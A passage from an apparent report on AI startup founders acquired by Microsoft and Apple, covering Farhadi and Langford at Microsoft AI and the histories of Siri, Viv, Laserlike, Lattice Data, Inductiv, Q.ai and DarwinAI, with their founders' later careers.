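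In an interview that month with GeekWire, Farhadi predicted that AI companies would compete on cost, reliability and specialization more than on building ever larger models. He argued that for much business work, a narrower model is better if it matches a bigger one "at a fraction of a cost." Microsoft, for example, was developing a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic based on the clinic's data. In 2024 Farhadi had already predicted a "ginormous ocean of models," each good at certain things, and rejected the idea of one model that does everything.

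Microsoft has made price the main selling point of its latest models. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (17 November 2026) reports that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. MAI Cyber 2 Flash beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity test at less than 2% of the cost per task. XNOR-Net made a similar trade-off ten years earlier, although its users had to give up much more accuracy.

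In early 2025, Farhadi told GeekWire that "open source will win." He still calls himself "a big advocate of open source," but he now leads the development of frontier models that Microsoft keeps closed. He told GeekWire in August that the industry had changed since his time at Ai2, because Western companies now offered more credible open models. He didn't rule out an open release by Microsoft, though none seemed likely soon.

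Farhadi is also an unusual person to lead a team named after superintelligence. In 2024 he dismissed artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work, as "marketing jargon." He joked that students who used the acronym would graduate six months late. When he was asked about AGI again at Microsoft, he said, "I don't understand what that means."

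### Langford's criticism of Microsoft AI

John Langford, a machine learning researcher who helped found the AI Frontiers group at Microsoft Research, left Microsoft in the autumn of 2026 after it moved the group into Microsoft AI. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) describes Microsoft AI's philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research," by which he means making models bigger and improving their data instead of looking for better designs. AI Frontiers had about 50 people, and Langford writes that its other founding leaders seem to have reached the same conclusion.

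Langford accepts that scaling works and that its returns are more predictable, but thinks Microsoft AI is giving up too much for them. His main example is a new model design his group worked on. Experiments at ByteDance suggest that a variant of it might perform like a model twice its size, which could save a lot of money on training and use. Langford has an obvious interest in the value of his group's work, but his argument doesn't depend on that one design.

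Microsoft gives a different account. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft Research said AI Frontiers would continue its work in the new structure. Both accounts could be partly right, since Microsoft may have meant to keep the group going and then lost its leaders.

Langford blames the leaders of Microsoft AI who came from Inflection AI, the startup Suleyman ran before he joined Microsoft. He also faults Microsoft Research, which in his view let the group go after it had done good work. He does not name Farhadi, who came from Ai2 and had been at Microsoft for only about five months when the group moved. Farhadi's public remarks don't suggest that he believes in scaling alone either, but his team builds the models, so he will have some influence over whether new research gets into them.

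## The founders of Siri, Laserlike, Lattice Data and Q.ai

Siri, like Xnor.ai, grew out of work at a nonprofit research institute. In 2003 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, chose SRI International in California to lead CALO, a five-year project to build a software assistant for office work. The project cost $150 million and involved about 500 people. Adam Cheyer, an SRI engineer, was responsible for combining the work of its 27 teams into one assistant.

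Dag Kittlaus, a general manager at Motorola, liked a simpler assistant that SRI had designed for phones. He couldn't persuade Motorola to adopt it, so in 2007 he quit and joined SRI. According to a 2013 HuffPost history of Siri, Cheyer doubted that the research could support a profitable business, but Kittlaus talked him into starting one. Tom Gruber became the third founder and the chief technology officer.

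### What the Siri app could do

The Siri app came out in February 2010. It drew on 42 web services and could reserve a table, buy tickets or call a taxi. Siri interpreted a request using a model of the things people ask for, rather than trying to work out the request's grammar as older language software did. A restaurant, for example, has a cuisine, a price range, a rating and an address, so the app could match a request to these properties and pick the action the user most probably wanted. When Gruber asked it at a conference for a romantic Italian place near his office, it combined information from eight services into one answer.

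The model also helped Siri work out what users meant when it misheard them. HuffPost compares the model to a hotel concierge in a noisy lobby who hears "closest coffee shop" as "closest call Felicia." The concierge can guess that the guest wants a place, because people rarely ask for the closest person.

The app covered a limited number of subjects, and users couldn't easily tell which ones. In Info-Tech Research Group's interview *Siri Creator*, Cheyer imagines someone asking how many hairs a grasshopper has on its leg and getting a search for restaurants named Grasshopper. The app therefore offered menus and let people type as well as talk. Typing "ro" brought up romantic comedies, rodeos and tea rooms, so people came across subjects they hadn't known it covered. Speaking about 15 years later, Cheyer says the app completed 95% of its tasks, but he doesn't explain how the company measured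 this.

Siri also had a way to make money. Weber explains in *Secrets of Siri*, an article for the Computer History Museum, that a hotel could pay Siri a commission on each completed booking, which would be worth far more than an advertisement that might lead to one.

### What Apple kept

Steve Jobs phoned Kittlaus about three weeks after the release and asked to meet the next day. Cheyer remembers telling Jobs, "If it's going to be a feature hidden away, then we're not interested," according to Brandeis University's *Serious About Siri*. Apple bought the company that spring. Press reports put the price at $150 million to $250 million, and Cheyer later said it was about $200 million. Siri had already agreed to let Verizon install the app on all its new Android phones, but Apple canceled the deal.

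Apple relaunched Siri on the iPhone 4S in October 2011. The new version answered aloud, understood several languages and worked with about a dozen of Apple's own tools, such as email and weather. But Apple had disconnected it from most outside services. Fortune (2012) reported that restaurant bookings returned only in 2012, in an update that also added sports data and Yelp reviews.

Industry insiders told HuffPost that Apple's size made it harder to reach agreements with those services, because each deal needed far more lawyers and meetings than at a startup. Apple also had to make Siri work in nearly 100 countries. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from Apple.

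Jobs's view of Siri is known mainly through its founders. Gruber remembers him saying that people wouldn't have to "tap and type all the time anymore." Jobs wanted people only to speak to Siri, and Cheyer argued with him because he thought typing helped beginners find out what it could do.

### When the Siri founders left, and why

Kittlaus left Apple in October 2011, about three weeks after the relaunch. He had been there roughly 18 months, so he probably gave up some retention pay if his terms were typical. Unnamed sources told the news site AllThingsD that the departure was friendly and long planned, that his family was in Chicago, and that he wanted time off and time to think about new businesses (summarized in MacRumors, 2011).

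Kittlaus continued to defend Siri in public, both in June 2012, when users were complaining about what it couldn't do, and in 2018, when he disputed parts of an article in The Information about infighting on the Siri team.

Cheyer, who had become a director of engineering in Apple's iPhone software group, left in 2012. Two years later he told Wired that he was proud of Siri but that "in many ways it could have been more," as quoted in iClarified's *Siri Co-Founders Working On Next-Generation Personal Assistant 'Viv'* (2014). He has since said that Siri was supposed to start with about 15 built-in apps and then open to every developer, as the iPhone had. He told Info-Tech Research Group that this plan "got left on the cutting room floor after Steve Jobs died." Jobs died the day after the relaunch.

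Cheyer didn't present this criticism of what Apple did with Siri as his reason for leaving, but it probably mattered, because he built his next company around the part he thought was missing. Turnover above and around him was also high. Luc Julia, who took over from Kittlaus, left after ten months, and in 2012 Apple dismissed Scott Forstall, the executive in charge of iPhone software.

Gruber stayed for eight years and led a group that designed and prototyped new features for Siri. MacRumors' *Last Siri Co-Founder, Tom Gruber, Retires From Apple* (2018) reports that when he left in July 2018, an Apple spokesperson said he was retiring to pursue "personal interests in photography and ocean conservation." In *The last of Siri’s original bosses leaves Apple*, Search Engine Land suspected that his departure was related to Apple's recent reorganization under John Giannandrea, partly because the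 head of search left at about the same time. Apple's explanation fits what Gruber did next at least as well, since he became an adviser to a network working to reduce ocean plastic pollution.

Siri's founders gave the Computer History Museum a joint interview in 2013 on the condition that it stay private until they agreed to release it, because Apple was still developing Siri. The museum had to wait about a decade, so most of their public comments in the years after they left were more guarded than they might have been.

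### After Siri

Cheyer and Kittlaus founded Viv Labs in 2012 with Chris Brigham, another member of the Siri team. Scientific American's *Move Over, Siri* reports that Siri handled about 20 subjects, while Viv was meant to draw on thousands of online services and combine them. Cheyer says Viv did this by writing a short program for each request, in about 50 milliseconds. If you asked whether it would be raining when your sister's flight landed, the program would look up the flight's destination and arrival time, then request a forecast for that place and hour.

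Samsung bought Viv in 2016 and used it in its assistant, Bixby. Cheyer joined Samsung, where he led product engineering for Bixby and worked with outside developers. By his count the technology reached half a billion devices, and this time developers could add their own services. He concedes that it "wasn't a commercial success" and blames marketing. Weber agrees that Samsung promoted its assistant less than Apple had, but adds that neither company accepted the founders' idea of an assistant at the center of a web of connected services. Since two quite different buyers turned the idea down, Apple probably wasn't the only obstacle to it.

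Airbnb acquired Cheyer's most recent company, GamePlanner.AI, and he became Airbnb's vice president of AI experience. In *Hey Siri, who made you?*, a February 2026 episode of the Masters of Scale podcast, he said he had "quietly stepped away" six months earlier and had not decided what to do next.

On the same podcast he said that Siri, Viv and GamePlanner had each sold for around $200 million, and that this was deliberate. One senior executive at a large company can approve a purchase of that size, but at $1 billion a single opponent can block it. He also avoided earning revenue, because once a startup has sales, buyers value it at a multiple of them. The Siri app was also free, so Apple could shut it down without upsetting paying customers. The reported prices of Turi and Xnor.ai were also about $200 million, which fits his argument, although their founders may have had other reasons to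 accept.

Kittlaus went on to co-found Riva Health, which uses a smartphone to help people manage high blood pressure and heart disease.

Gruber has become known for what he calls humanistic AI. In a 2017 TED talk, given while he was still at Apple, he defined it as AI "designed to meet human needs by collaborating and augmenting people," according to MacStories' *Siri's Co-Creator Shares His Vision for the Future of AI*. His main example was a personal memory that could remind you of someone's name, how to pronounce it and what you last talked about. In talks in 2019 and 2020, he also discussed the dangers of misaligned AI, which pursues something other than what people want.

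Some of Gruber's later work is relevant to protecting the very sensitive information that a personal memory would hold. UX Magazine's *Forging Humanistic AI*, an undated interview, introduces him as chief AI strategy officer of Sherpa.ai. The company uses federated learning, in which each participant trains a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. According to *A Brief History of Tom*, the biography on his website, he also advises more than a dozen companies.

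### Laserlike

Laserlike's founders, Steven Baker, Anand Shukla and Srinivasan Venkatachary, later returned to Google, where all three had been engineers before starting the company in 2015. Laserlike recommended websites based on people's interests and browsing history, and it raised more than $24 million. Apple bought it in 2018, but the deal became public only the next year, when a spokesperson confirmed it to The Information (Tilley, *Apple Acquires Machine Learning Startup in Boost for AI Group*).

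At Apple, the founders worked on search, including the results shown in Siri and in Spotlight, the search box on Apple devices. Apple was developing technology that might one day compete with Google, while Google was paying Apple an estimated $18 billion to $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on Apple devices.

In November 2022 The Information reported that Laserlike's founders had returned to Google, which it called "a potential blow" to Apple's search team (quoted in MacTech, 2022). Venkatachary became a vice president of engineering at Google under James Manyika, and Baker and Shukla joined his team, according to the report.

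The report relied on unnamed people, and the many articles that followed mostly repeated it, though some changed details. AppleInsider wrote that the three founders had led a search team of 200 people, but The Information had described Venkatachary only as a senior director in that team, and its figure for the team's size came from one person. MediaPost's *Key Exec Driving Apple Web Search Leaves To Rejoin Google* was more cautious, reporting that "at least one" founder had left. Venkatachary's move is the best documented of the three because The Information gave his title and named his new boss.

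The coverage doesn't include a reason for the move, which happened roughly four years after the sale, when a typical grant of retention shares would have finished vesting.

### Lattice Data and Inductiv

Christopher Ré, like Guestrin, combined startups with a university post. He was a Stanford professor when Apple bought two companies he had co-founded, Lattice Data in 2017 and Inductiv in 2020.

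Lattice Data dealt with "dark data," information in documents and images that nobody has put into a database. The company built on DeepDive, a Stanford project that had received $20 million from DARPA over six years. DeepDive treats each possible fact as uncertain and uses a network called a factor graph to connect it to other facts and rules that make it more or less likely.

Suppose one news article seems to say that Ana Ruiz works for a bank, and another that she works for an airline. A simple program would record both claims. DeepDive could also take into account that most people have one employer and that the second article is hard to read, and estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Because it can extract facts and correct errors at the same time, evidence about one fact can change its estimate of another.

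Rao (2017) reported in *Apple Just Acquired This Little-Known Artificial Intelligence Startup* that Apple had confirmed its purchase of Lattice Data to Fortune. The usually cited price of about $200 million comes from TechCrunch. Ré was Lattice's chief scientist. Another founder, Michael Cafarella, was a professor at the University of Michigan and had co-created Hadoop, the system GraphLab's developers later used for comparison.

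Inductiv worked on a related problem. Its software automatically found and corrected errors in data that was already in a table. If a postal code appears with Chicago in 50 customer records and with Boston in one, the Boston record is probably wrong, and other columns may help confirm it. According to the University of Waterloo's *Waterloo-based AI start-up Inductiv acquired by Apple* (2020), the technology came from HoloClean, a project Ré had started in 2017 with Ihab Ilyas of Waterloo and Theodoros Rekatsinas of the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

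Inductiv's engineers moved to Apple in the spring of 2020 to work on machine learning projects, including Siri. It is less clear what the founders did. When SiliconANGLE (2020) checked LinkedIn that May, an engineer already had a new job at Apple, but Ilyas still described himself as Inductiv's chief executive. Earley wrote in *Apple acquires machine learning start-up Inductiv Inc* that it was unclear whether any of the three founders would join Apple.

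Reports that Apple "hired" Ré are unconfirmed. He was an associate professor in Stanford's AI Lab when Apple bought Inductiv, three years after buying Lattice.

### PrimeSense and Q.ai

Aviad Maizels left Apple and then sold it a second company, Q.ai. He had earlier co-founded PrimeSense, an Israeli maker of 3D sensors for game consoles, which Apple bought in 2013 for an estimated $350 million. PrimeSense's technology became central to Face ID, according to Ynetnews' *Apple acquires Israeli AI startup q.ai in second deal with PrimeSense founder*.

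Maizels founded Q.ai in 2022, shortly after leaving Apple, with Avi Barliya and Yonatan Wexler, who became chief technology officer. The company worked in secret on helping devices recognize whispered speech and on improving sound in noisy places. Reuters describes a patent application for using "facial skin micromovements" to detect words that a person speaks or only mouths. The same signals could identify the person and estimate their emotions, heart rate and breathing rate.

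If the technology works well enough, it could let people use Siri without those nearby hearing what they ask, which would fix an old weakness. But it would also give Apple a new kind of personal data to protect, and Apple hasn't said how it will use the technology.

Other estimates of the price are lower than the Financial Times' figure of nearly $2 billion. Liang and Hsiao cite Reuters' sources for about $1.6 billion, and Calcalist's *Apple acquires secretive Israeli AI startup Q.ai for $1.5 billion* gives a slightly lower figure. Even at $1.5 billion, Q.ai would be Apple's second-largest acquisition, after the headphone maker Beats in 2014. Q.ai had no revenue and about 100 employees, so Apple paid roughly $15 million to $20 million per employee.

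Globes' *Q.ai founders, employees share $1b from Apple exit* puts the founders' and employees' share at $1 billion, which would be at least half the total. Calcalist argues that Apple was partly paying for Maizels' return. That seems likely, since he had already helped Apple turn a startup's sensor into an iPhone feature.

All three founders and the staff agreed to join Apple. The founders' titles there are unconfirmed. Maizels, who already knew what working at Apple was like, said in a statement quoted by MacTech (2026) that joining the company "opens extraordinary possibilities for pushing boundaries."

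### Other founders

Alexander Wong is one of the few lesser-known founders whose role at Apple is fairly well documented. He helped build DarwinAI, a Canadian company that used AI to inspect manufactured parts and also made AI models smaller and faster. Apple bought it in early 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that Wong had become a director in Apple's AI group. The Org's *Alexander Wong*, an undated listing, lists him at Apple and as a professor at the University of Waterloo. Vipul Ved Prakash, the search chief who left at about the same time as Gruber, came to Apple with Topsy in 2013.

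| Founder | Startup | Sold to Apple | Role at Apple | Left Apple | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vipul Ved Prakash | Topsy | 2013 | Head of search technology | 2018 | Unconfirmed |
| Nicolas Pinto | Perceptio | 2015 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Blaise Thomson | VocalIQ | 2015 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Alexander Wong | DarwinAI | 2024 | Director in the AI group | Apparently still there | Apple and University of Waterloo, by an undated listing |
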